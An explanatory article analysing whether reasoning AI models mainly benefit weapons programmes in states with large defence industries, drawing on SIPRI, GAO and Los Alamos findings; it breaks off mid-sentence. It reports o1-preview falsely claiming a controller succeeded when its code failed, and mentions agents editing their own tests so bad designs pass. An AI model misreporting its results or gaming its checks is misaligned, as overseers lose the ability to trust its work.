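# Reasoning AI models and weapons engineering in states with large defence industries

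## What reasoning models, uplift and a defence industrial base are

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Such models do well at mathematics, programming and the calculations engineers do every day, and weapons programmes employ many engineers. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, lists as an open question when and how AI will speed up militarily significant science and technology. On one view, the gain goes mostly to states that already have large defence industries, because they can build and test what a model helps them design. A small state or an armed group may use the same model but lack the facilities to build what it helps design.

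### How a reasoning model differs from earlier language models

The change dates from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared the new series with GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, the full o1 model solved 74%, and o1-preview, the version available to the public, solved about 45%. When people cite a study from Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, they also usually mean the full o1. OpenAI cautioned that beating people with doctorates on a science test does not make a model their equal in all respects, and this is still true.

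The training had changed. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Before o1, the last step was usually to collect people's preferences between answers and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. For a reasoning model, developers add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score, on problems that a computer can score by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and counts it as an advance because it needs no human feedback. The score can come from a known answer or from the share of software tests that a program passes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds two sources that matter more to engineers: whether a solution satisfies its constraints and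 how it performs in a simulator.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the fullest account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with an ordinary language model and gave it problems with known answers. The model wrote out some working and then an answer. A program scored the answer and checked the layout, but did not otherwise assess the working. The algorithm samples several attempts at each problem and compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts in eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm then updates the model to make text like the right attempts more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable.

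During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to check earlier steps and try other approaches, though nobody had supplied examples of either. However, this first version mixed English and Chinese in its working and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, and DeepSeek needed several more rounds of training to fix these problems. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method depends on hard questions, enough computing power and a reliable way of checking answers.

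A shelf will show why intermediate steps help. Suppose a board that spans 90 cm between two supports sags 2 mm under a row of books. How far will the same kind of board sag over 120 cm, with the same weight of books per centimetre? The span has grown by a third, and a model that answers at once may simply add a third to the sag and give 2.7 mm. That is badly wrong. The formula for an evenly loaded board resting on two supports is

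sag = 5wL⁴ / 384EI

where w is the load per unit of length, L the span, E the stiffness of the wood and I a quantity that depends on the board's cross-section. Only L has changed, so the sag grows by (120/90)⁴, or about 3.16 times, to 6.3 mm. Now suppose the owner wants the sag back at 2 mm. I rises with the cube of the thickness, so the board must be thicker by the cube root of 3.16, which is about 1.47. An 18 mm board becomes one of 26.4 mm (ignoring the extra weight of the wood).

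A reasoning model writes out a chain of steps like this one, and it can check its answer by putting 26.4 mm back into the formula to see whether the result is 2 mm. Earlier models could also write out steps if a user asked, and their answers were often better when they did. The newer training rewards steps that lead to right answers, so the model produces them more reliably and without being asked. Any current model will get the shelf right, but real engineering requires much longer chains, where one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Calculation also can't show whether this particular board has a knot in it, so somebody has to load the shelf to find out.

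Longer working uses more test-time compute, the computing power a model spends on a problem rather than during training. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more test-time compute. Its 74% on the AIME came from one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts gave 83%, and having a trained scoring function pick from 1,000 attempts gave 93%. More attempts also helped in programming. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold medal threshold, when allowed 10,000. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls test-time compute and training compute roughly interchangeable on hard reasoning tasks.

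Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks that are impossible at a low setting become possible when the user pays for more computing, so a model's failure in a cheap test is weak evidence that it would fail for a ministry with a large budget. Thousands of attempts are useful only to someone who can tell the good ones from the bad. In a programming contest, software checks the attempts, but a weapons engineer may need a simulator or a test stand.

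### What models and agents can do in late 2026

DeepSeek's 2025 model could not use a search engine or a calculator. The systems that matter now are agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. They write code, run it, read the result and try again. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But results are uneven. According to OpenAI's figures from November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed without help 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks related to running finished models.

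METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, defined as the time those tasks take a skilled person. In its original chart, this length grew exponentially for leading models. The November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended work, and models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

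METR's guide to these task lengths, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer with little background could finish in two hours, since METR keeps its tasks self-contained. By contrast, an engineer who has spent fifteen years on one engine works with a great deal of context, some of it tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. All of these measurements also come from software and AI research, where a computer can check much of the work soon after an agent has done it. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the results carry over to guidance systems or hulls.

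### Uplift

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do on set tasks. Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with a model and what they would achieve with their best alternative. One of these outcomes usually never happened, so it has to be estimated.

The same model, with the same capability, can provide different amounts of uplift depending on the alternatives available. Suppose a design team needs ten weeks for a structural analysis with its present software and staff, and seven weeks with a model. The uplift is three weeks if the team has no faster alternative, but only one week if it could have hired a specialist firm and finished in eight. Comparing the model with other available models gives a narrower figure, the marginal uplift.

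*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the threat intelligence team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a simpler baseline. It treats uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at three aspects: speed, scale and depth. The report applies these to computer intrusions without formally defining them, but they are easy to apply to an engineering office. Speed would mean finishing the same analysis sooner, scale would mean examining forty designs with the staff that used to examine four, and depth would mean solving a problem that nobody in the office could have solved without AI.

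The choice of baseline matters for the view that states with large defence industries gain most from reasoning models. Such a state already has thousands of experienced engineers and its own simulation codes, so its uplift on any single calculation may well be smaller than a poorer actor's. Those who hold the view must therefore mean that the state can use far more of the help. The pattern seems to be reversed in computer intrusion, where Anthropic reports that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. But an intrusion is entirely software and needs no manufacturing.

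### The defence industrial base

A defence industrial base comprises the firms, laboratories, workforce, suppliers and test sites that design, make and maintain a state's weapons. The best-known part is a few large contractors that assemble complete systems, but the base also includes makers of components and materials, government laboratories and proving grounds. The US defence department wants AI used throughout the base. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defense*, a briefing by Gaskins from the department's industrial policy office, mentions design, development, operations, maintenance and support. It also warns that the AI industry's own capacity, supply chains and workforce lag behind innovation.

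The size of the defence industrial base varies enormously between states. It is usually measured by arms revenue, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) defines as income from selling military goods and services to military customers. Lopes da Silva (2026), in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*, reports that the hundred largest companies had a record combined arms revenue of $766 billion. Two state news outlets relayed SIPRI's national totals, Sputnik for China in *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026) and Xinhua for Japan and South Korea in *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026).

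| State | Companies in the top 100 | Arms revenue, 2025 | Share of the total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | $352 billion | 46% | Lopes da Silva |
| China | 8 | $98 billion | 13% | Sputnik |
| Russia | 2 | $45.5 billion | 5.9% | Lopes da Silva |
| Japan | 6 | $17.7 billion | 2.3% | Xinhua |
| South Korea | 4 | $16.3 billion | 2.1% | Xinhua |

The nine Middle Eastern companies on the list together took in $39 billion, about a ninth of the American figure. Most states have no company on it. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the previous year's ranking, included companies from some two dozen countries.

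Revenue is a rough guide to what an industry can make. SIPRI assigns a company's whole arms revenue, including sales by foreign subsidiaries, to the country where it has its headquarters, and it lists only two Russian companies because it lacks data on others. Prices also differ between countries. Russia's listed companies earned less than a tenth of what the American ones did in 2024, yet Scarazzato and colleagues cite reports that Russia made 1.3 million 152 mm artillery shells that year, up from 250,000 in 2022.

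Even large defence industries face shortages. Russia has too few skilled workers for the production rates it plans and relies on foreign electronics that sanctions restrict. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, so American and European producers depend on a rival for materials that go into advanced weapons. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) describes how demand and new technology are also drawing companies whose business is mainly civilian into the defence industrial base. Two AI-focused firms new to SIPRI's ranking, Anduril (115%) and Palantir (67%), grew fastest in 2025.

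### From requirement to fielded system

A weapon begins as a requirement, a statement by the armed forces of what they need. Engineers turn it into a concept and then a detailed design, and build prototypes. Testing starts with components and moves on to the whole system, and engineers usually have to revise the design more than once as a result. The weapon then goes into production, is delivered to units that have trained to use it, and is maintained for decades. A fielded system is one that has completed testing and production and entered service.

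Engineers often draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirement to the smallest components, and the right arm runs back up as engineers join the parts and test them together. Much of the work on the left arm is calculation and writing, while the right arm needs hardware. Problems on the right arm can be expensive even for the richest industry. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 F-35 combat aircraft in 2024, on average 238 days late, and Scarazzato and colleagues trace the delays mostly to the integration of hardware and software upgrades. In 2023, the US defence department estimated that developing and buying the F-35 would cost $485 billion and keeping it in service would cost almost $1.6 trillion.

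Technology readiness levels are a nine-point scale for rating how mature a technology is. The US space agency NASA devised the scale, and defence ministries later adopted it. At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principle, at level 6 a prototype has worked in a realistic setting, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. Anthropic's team uses the scale to rate the weapons projects it has found among Claude's users. A state can reach level 9 with a handful of working systems and no factory able to make a thousand, because the scale does not measure production capacity.

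## The claim that states with large defence industries gain most

The argument for this claim has four steps, and different evidence would count against each.

1. *Hard reasoning holds up some problems in weapons development.* This would be false if programmes mostly waited for money, materials, test ranges or political decisions. A team that queues two years for a test range gains nothing by finishing its calculations in a week.
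2. *Reasoning models now supply that kind of reasoning.* This would be false if models did well on problems with known answers but gave engineers nothing they could use on a real design.
3. *Turning an answer into a weapon takes industry.* This is false for a weapon that consists only of software, and for an actor who can buy the difficult parts ready-made.
4. *So states with large defence industries gain most.* This would be false if smaller industries gained more, or if large ones were too slow to use the help.

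That states with large defence industries gain most doesn't quite follow from the premise that weapons require industry. An actor with no industry would gain little, but the gain need not keep growing with the size of the industry. A mid-ranking state with good factories and too few engineers might gain more than a superpower with plenty of both. The argument also needs the premise that even the largest industries are short of reasoning and can use more of it.

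### What Los Alamos found in 2024

*Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence on whether models can do this kind of work. Researchers from Los Alamos were meeting colleagues at the University of Michigan when OpenAI released o1-preview, and the model became the main subject of the meeting. Almost twenty researchers, most of them mid-career, each chose a meaningful problem in science, mathematics or security. They had five and a half days to solve it with o1-preview, not the full o1, and most took three working days.

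The group examined 16 problems. The researcher on each problem gave scores from 1 to 5 for novelty, productivity, solution quality, the model's strength as a colleague and the importance of access to it. Researchers rated the solution acceptable or better in 80% of the projects and strong or better in 40%. Novelty was usually modest. Most participants placed the model at the level of a master's or doctoral student, and many thought they had worked at least twice as fast with it.

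These are the participants' own estimates, and nobody solved the same problems without the model for comparison. Pruet and colleagues say that the study was not rigorous and that no expert in survey design helped with the scales. The individual projects are more informative than the averages.

| Problem | What o1-preview did | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra for a quantum algorithm | Gave a correct result | About an hour instead of about a day, including the check |
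| Geometry of colour perception | Solved a simple case, then made a sign error in the realistic one | Two days instead of two weeks |
| Moving old simulation code to graphics processors | Gave working code within minutes, which ran 240 times faster in a simple case | Significant gain, smaller for complex code |
| Length and time scales in turbulent combustion | Reached right answers after frequent hints | Minimal gain |
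| Forecasting turbulence from a few sensors | Kept returning to a method that produced numerical errors | Slower than with the previous model |
| Stabilising an unstable system | Gave wrong answers and presented them as solutions | Problem not solved |

The last problem resembles steering a car whose wheel sometimes works in reverse, without the driver knowing when. The researcher had solved it in doctoral work and believed the model had never seen the solution. At one point, o1-preview reported that its controller had succeeded from 100 of 100 starting points, but the system went out of control when the researcher ran the code. Told of this, the model attributed the failure to numerical errors and produced a new version that failed in the same way.

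Another participant asked the model to design fusion targets, the small capsules that lasers compress in fusion experiments, and tested the designs in a simulation. The goal was a yield above 10¹⁷ neutrons. After about ten simulations, the best designs were near or a little above 10¹⁶. In the participant's previous work, an ordinary optimisation method had reached 10¹⁷ fairly early and eventually went well past 10¹⁸. The model's explanations sounded like a professional designer's but sometimes had the physics backwards. The participant thought a physicist would notice this at once, but someone who knew more about AI than physics might not. The participant was still very impressed and expected the model to be most useful as a sounding board for experts.

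*Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* has very little on which actors gain. The government's record of the report places all sixteen authors at Los Alamos or the University of Michigan, so the study includes no poorly equipped team for comparison. The top score for access meant that a team without the model would be at a "marked disadvantage" to teams that had it, which compares teams by their access to the model, not by the industry behind them. The conclusion argues that the benefits depend on the right "ecosystem", and it recalls the reactors, accelerators and new organisations that the United States built at the start of the nuclear age. The study didn't test this argument for American investment.

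There is some indirect evidence, though. In the quantum algorithms project, the gain depended strongly on being able to check the output quickly. In a project on the statistics of nuclear safety limits, the researcher supplied the useful idea by noticing that the model's equations resembled a formula already in use, and the model then confirmed this almost instantly. Both results favour laboratories with many experts. But no novices took part, so the study can't show how much less a novice would have gained.

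The 2024 Los Alamos results, including o1-preview's sign errors, are badly out of date as a measure of what models can do. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) already described agents built on reasoning models that contributed to many scientific disciplines. The Los Alamos researcher had to run the model's code to find out that it failed. In the tests in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models working alone wrote control software for simulated drones, flew them and revised the code after each flight. The best of these models produced reliable software in the easier settings, though none solved the hardest ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

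### Electricity and the industrial dependency hypothesis

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) give a historical reason to expect that which states gain will depend on their industry. They study general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread to many uses and need changes in other technologies to have their full effect. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and Ding and Dafoe think AI will plausibly be another.

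The industrial dependency hypothesis is that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base *in that technology*. Such a technology has far more civilian than military uses, so most of the money, talent and improvement is in the civilian economy. A military can buy a generator anywhere, for example, but it needs a steady supply of electrical engineers, equipment and spare parts to use electricity in its signals, guns, ships and workshops.

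Electricity helped armed forces directly through radio, searchlights and the electric firing of guns, and indirectly by powering factories. Electric motors' share of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing rose from less than 5% in 1899 to 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe regard cheap and plentiful electricity as a driver of such surges. For AI, the equivalent would be models that make arms factories more productive, whether or not the models design any weapons.

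The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. Russia was a first-rank power before 1914, and in 1904 its forces had been the first to jam an enemy's radio signals in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans listened to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain had a strong electrical industry to draw on, and it broke German ciphers and tracked German naval communications.

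To check whether Russia was simply poorer or worse organised, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. It therefore seems to have kept up in a narrow technology while falling behind in a general one. The comparison is imperfect because these submarines also used electricity and Russia relied on Germany for their diesel-electric engines. Ding and Dafoe also caution against generalising from this single case.

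The Russian example raises a problem for the claim about defence industries. The Russian military promoted electricity by funding research, training scientists and testing equipment, and it was the country's largest buyer of electricity. This did not make up for a weak civilian electrical industry. For AI, the equivalent of that civilian industry is data centres and large numbers of AI engineers, which a state with many shipyards and shell factories can lack. The hypothesis therefore supports the claim for the United States and China, which have both kinds of industry. A state with a large arms industry and few AI engineers would be closer to Russia in 1914.

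Ding and Dafoe also suggest that the largest military effects of AI might not arrive until around the 2050s if it follows the timetable of earlier technologies. About four decades passed between the first practical generators and electricity's transformation of American manufacturing in the 1920s. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The current use of models for weapons work doesn't refute Ding and Dafoe's prediction, because Russia's radio jamming in 1904 was also an early success and did not lead to general adoption.

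Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, makes the same point about organisations in the OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues, which has the same first author as the Los Alamos report. He thinks AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. A large defence industry is of little use if the military it supplies is slow to change its procedures.

### Building what a model designs

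Industry might still matter even if models became far better than any human engineer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI, vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, that produces the technical plan for a comprehensive missile defence. The paper adds that the speed of building the defence "may still rely on a nation's preexisting industrial capacity".

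The claim is made in one cautious sentence, without data. The historical example given is about adoption rather than industrial capacity, since Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany adopted it more systematically in the Second. Still, the logic is good. If every state can get an excellent design, having one is no longer an advantage, and the ability to build it becomes scarce. Better models would then make factories more valuable, at least until models can also help a state build factories. Anthropic lists whether they can as a critical question for future research.

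In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. Ten years at that rate would bring a hundred years of ordinary progress, so navies in 2040 would have technology that planners would otherwise expect in about 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and rely on being hard to find. Before the last submarine's first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's planned life.

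The factor of ten is an assumption with modest evidence behind it, and the paper avoids predictions. Researchers have long tried to use AI to separate a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise. Generative models also show some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make sensitive detectors more practical, but as of February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough in those materials.

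Few states could afford the many sensors needed to watch an ocean, the vessels to place them and the crews to maintain them, which seems to support the claim. But the example also shows that states with large defence industries have more to lose. By the paper's count, three NATO countries and Russia rely on hidden submarines as a central part of nuclear deterrence. A state without such submarines would lose nothing if the sea became transparent.

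A state whose weapons AI made obsolete could not respond quickly. Generous and colleagues note that formal construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If a rival made the breakthrough first, a state with an enormous defence industry could end up worse off. Whether such states gain most therefore depends on whether one subtracts the value of the weapons that AI makes obsolete from their gains.

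### The case that weaker actors gain more

Added expertise helps most where there was none before. A laboratory with two hundred control engineers gets some benefit from the equivalent of ten more, but a workshop that gains its first can attempt projects it previously had to rule out. If a model supplies the same skill to both, the laboratory loses an advantage it spent decades building.

Ding and Dafoe discuss two political scientists who have suggested that some technologies could narrow the gaps between states. Daniel Drezner expects general-purpose technologies to do this more than prestige projects such as space programmes, because private firms lead them and their fixed costs are low. Michael Horowitz has suggested that if military AI stays close to civilian AI, it will spread quickly and could narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other states. He treats this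 as only one scenario, and computing costs could still shut out all but the wealthiest countries.

Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a generator is not the same as electrifying an army. Their argument is good for electricity but may be weaker for AI. Unlike a generator, a reasoning model can explain how to use the model, write the software that connects it to other systems and help find faults. It supplies part of the skill whose absence held Russia back, although probably not the tacit knowledge.

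Computer intrusion provides direct evidence of levelling. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. These cases show how quickly an advantage in skilled labour can shrink when labour is the only barrier, but they don't establish that the same will happen with physical weapons.

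Some physical weapons take industry to produce, but that industry need not belong to the actor who gains from them. People have adapted consumer drones to carry and drop grenades without owning the factories that made the drones. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many states already depend heavily on Chinese manufacturers for drone and robot components. An actor who can buy such products can rely on another country's industry, at least until the supplier or a government stops the sales.

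Access to models is also widening. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did worse than the best closed models in Anthropic's drone tests, but Anthropic warns against treating the gap as evidence of safety. It thinks its results suggest that the beneficiaries are largely groups with few resources, which gain expertise they never had, and states that can't employ enough analysts or engineers. It expects a lack of materials to still hold many of them back, and it did not measure uplift directly.

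Research spending also supports the levelling view. The United States spent about $78 billion on defence research and development in 2016, more than seven times the combined total of all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. A small state that pays for a model therefore benefits from research it could never have funded itself. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher they interviewed, foresees "new places" producing new things, and thinks this could change the balance of power if it happened quickly across the world.

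Generous and colleagues illustrate the costs with code-breaking. Half a dozen mathematicians might cost a million dollars a year and, if they are very efficient, produce one promising idea in that time. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300, each candidate would cost 30 cents, about three million times less than the mathematicians' idea, so it would be worth trying even if it were about three million times less likely to succeed.

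Generous and colleagues specify that the calculation works only when checking is cheap. If each candidate needed a physical test costing $10,000, sorting through a thousand of them would cost $10 million, and the actor with money and test sites would be ahead again. Even where checking is cheap, they do not conclude that small groups will win. They expect strategic advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on plentiful computing power and energy, which would favour whoever owns the data centres. The United States would do well on either account, but some large arms producers would not.

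### Relative gains and absolute effect

Much of the disagreement comes from whether gains are measured in absolute or proportional terms. Suppose a small state can field 10 guided missiles a year and a large one can field 1,000, and both adopt the same model. The small state, which had hardly any engineers, can now field 50 a year, five times as many as before. The large state, which already had good engineers, can field 1,500, an increase of only half, but that is 500 more missiles a year compared with the small state's 40.

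| | Before | After | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 10 | 50 | 400% | 40 missiles |
| Large state | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50% | 500 missiles |
| Large state's lead | 100 to 1, or 990 missiles | 30 to 1, or 1,450 missiles | | |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The small state gained eight times as much in percentage terms, and the ratio between the two fell from 100 to 30. Yet the large state added more than twelve times as many missiles as the small one, and its lead grew by 460. Whether AI narrows or widens the gap therefore depends on whether one looks at the ratio or the difference in the number of missiles.

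It is easy to work out when both will be true. Let the small state's output be *w* before the model arrives and *a* times as much afterwards, and let the large state's output be *L* before and *b* times as much afterwards. The ratio between them shrinks whenever *a* is greater than *b*. As long as both states gain something, the difference grows whenever

L / w > (a − 1) / (b − 1)

In the example, the left side is 100 and the right side is 4 divided by 0.5, or 8. The large state would have pulled further ahead in missiles from any starting lead greater than eight to one. If it had started with a lead of five to one, its lead would have shrunk on both measures. The claim is therefore more plausible for the United States against a very small producer than against China, whose listed companies earn more than a quarter as much from arms as the American ones.

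Military effect, however, depends on more than the number of missiles. Going from ten missiles to fifty may let a weak actor keep ships out of a narrow strait, while an extra 500 may add little for a large state that could already hit every target that mattered. Pruet and colleagues cite the war in Ukraine, where uncrewed systems combined with digital operations have undermined old assumptions about how well large weapons platforms survive. A weak actor that crosses a threshold of this kind could gain more in absolute effect as well, in which case the two views conflict.

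The claim about large defence industries is therefore strongest for the absolute effect on weapons that must be made in large numbers, tested for a long time or built from rare materials. The levelling view has its best case in relative gains, and in weapons that are cheap, built from bought parts or made of software. Evidence that a model makes a particular engineer 50% faster can't show which view is right, because it leaves out how many engineers each side has and what their factories can do with the extra work.

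## Finding the parts of a weapons programme that reasoning can speed up

A model that makes engineers faster shortens a weapons programme only if engineering work is delaying it. To find out, an analyst breaks the programme into tasks and identifies what is delaying each one, which is often the wait for a spare part or a signature.

### How long major programmes take and what delays them

Detailed public figures come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the defence department's most expensive programmes, on which the department plans to spend over $2.4 trillion. Of the 75 programmes in the largest category, 43 had reached initial operational capability, when some units have a usable version of the system and can operate and maintain it. They took an average of 132 months,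 or 11 years. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take 149 months.

That expectation is probably too optimistic. The average leaves out six heavily delayed programmes because they have not set a new date, and eight others postponed intermediate steps such as operational testing without moving the final date. All of these are very large projects, so the averages are a poor guide to a small drone or a software update.

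GAO lists immature technology, software faults and poor test results among the causes of delay. Individual programmes show more clearly what people were waiting for.

| Programme | What held it up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| T-7A training aircraft | Extra engineering analysis, late software, and too few test aircraft fit to fly | Most development testing now ends in April 2028 |
| Constellation-class frigate | Years of changes to an unstable design | Navy cut the order from 20 ships to two |
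| Army hypersonic missile | Missing and unclear work standards on the production line | Second battery at least six months late |
| MH-139A helicopter | Too few helicopters available for pilots to convert to the new type | Initial capability at least 14 months late |
| New engine for army helicopters | More time needed to fit the engine to two kinds of helicopter | Production start about three years late |

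A model could not have given the Air Force more helicopters for pilot training. It would more likely have helped with the frigate, although faster design work would have achieved little if the Navy kept changing what it wanted. The missile is harder to classify because a model can help write work standards, but somebody who knows the production line has to decide what those standards should be.

A lack of funding can also stop a programme. The president's budget request for 2026 included no money for the helicopter engine, and the contractors would have stopped work that year if Congress had not added $175 million. In a separate June 2026 report, GAO criticises a budget process that makes programmes secure long-term funding before the department knows what the military needs.

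Staff shortages seem to offer better, though indirect, support for the view that even the largest defence industry can use extra reasoning. Of the 48 programmes whose staffing GAO examined, 40 had problems. One needed eight months to a year to hire an outsider, obtain a security clearance and train them enough to contribute. These shortages were in the government offices that manage programmes, so they don't directly show that contractors' design teams lack engineers.

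### Asking what each task waits for

The analyst needs a list of tasks, their start and end dates, and a note of which tasks had to finish before others could start. For each task, the analyst can then ask when the next one could begin if all the reasoning in the current one were finished today. If the next task could begin today, reasoning was delaying the work. If it would still have to wait for castings due in March, production was the cause of the delay, however hard the engineers were working in the meantime.

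| Waiting for | Generic example | What a faster model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Engineers are comparing layouts for a cooling unit | The comparison finishes sooner |
| Data | Nobody has measured how a material behaves when hot | Very little until somebody measures it |
| Materials | The supplier will deliver an alloy in nine months | Nothing, unless engineers can use a substitute |
| Production | Only one machine in the workshop can make the part | The model may help plan the machine's time |
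| Testing | A prototype is in the queue for a test chamber | Preparation and analysis get shorter, but the queue does not |
| Approval | A safety board meets every three months | The paperwork is ready sooner, for the same meeting |

Most work involves several of these waits. Suppose engineers spend three weeks on calculations for the cooling unit, then wait six weeks for measurements and twelve for parts. The prototype waits eight weeks for the chamber and spends one week in it. The engineers analyse the results for two weeks, and approval takes another four. A project plan might list all 36 weeks as "engineering", but the work was waiting for calculations or analysis in only five of them, or 14%.

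A single label in an official report can also cover both reasoning and physical work. After "poor test results", for example, engineers may take a month to find the fault, which a model might help them do faster, and a workshop may then take a year to rebuild the hardware.

Engineers may have a powerful AI model but no data to give it, a problem that is easy to overlook. The Navy's MQ-25 drone programme has a digital twin, a computer model of the aircraft that should update continuously with data from the real one, but GAO reports that the manufacturers send the data once a quarter. Gaskins reports that companies also complained to the US defence department about isolated data repositories.

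The programme to replace the US president's aircraft is preparing 80 plans for certifying that the new planes are airworthy. By October 2025 the Air Force had approved seven of them. A model could help draft the plans, but Air Force officials would still have to judge whether each one is adequate.

An analyst also has to find the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that depend on one another, because the programme finishes sooner only if time is saved on that chain. The helicopter engine programme lost half of its software engineers and was still on schedule to test its software, while work on fitting the engine to the helicopters delayed production by years, so faster programming would probably not have brought production forward. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, describes the same situation in chip design, where a faster design tool saves no time if its output would have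 been ready before a compulsory review anyway.

### Why quick, checkable feedback matters

Among tasks held up by thinking, reasoning models are much better suited to those that resemble their training problems, where a computer can check each attempt quickly.

Software is the most suitable, since a computer can run a program's tests in minutes. A simulation may take hours or days, but it needs no hardware. Analysis of test data is also suitable because the test has already happened, and engineers can hold back some of the data to see whether the model's explanation fits it. At the other extreme, if a ministry asks what kind of ship its navy will need in twenty years, nobody can check the answer for a long time.

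OpenAI's data on how its researchers divide work with agents sorts AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This small share doesn't prove that agents plan badly, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

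The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests of automated research leave out the ambiguous goals researchers have to manage and the long waits they often face to learn whether a change has worked. Weapons engineers have both problems, and their waits can be far longer. The US Army spent seven years on an augmented-reality headset and produced almost 10,000 units that it will never field. Soldiers had to try the headsets to find that they were difficult to wear and no better than existing equipment, so a computer could not have scored this in advance.

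A fast check is useful only if it checks the right thing. Wang notes that passing a simulation shows how a chip design behaves only in the simulated cases. An agent that can edit its own tests may also "repair" them until a bad design passes, so Wang wants to keep the requirements and the official tests out of its reach.

Another difficulty for weapons programmes is that a simulation may not match reality. The US Army tested part of an air defence system with a computer model that nobody had accredited for that use, and later had to work with the contractor and its own testers to update the accreditation. To accredit a simulation, engineers compare it with measurements from real hardware. Engineers in a state with decades of test records can therefore trust more of the quick results from their simulations.

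Few American programmes can test a whole system on a computer. Of the 48 that GAO examined, four had or planned a digital twin of the complete system that met GAO's standards, and four were testing or planned to test a complete digital prototype. At least 30 of 41 had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype in realistic conditions. So even in the largest defence industry, models can get quick feedback on many components but seldom on the whole weapon.

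Faster design can also swamp the people who do the testing. Suppose a laboratory has two test rigs and each design occupies one rig for five working days. The laboratory can test two designs a week. If a model helps engineers to produce three designs a week, one more joins the queue every week, and after a year about 50 are waiting. The general condition for avoiding this, which Wang takes from queueing theory, is

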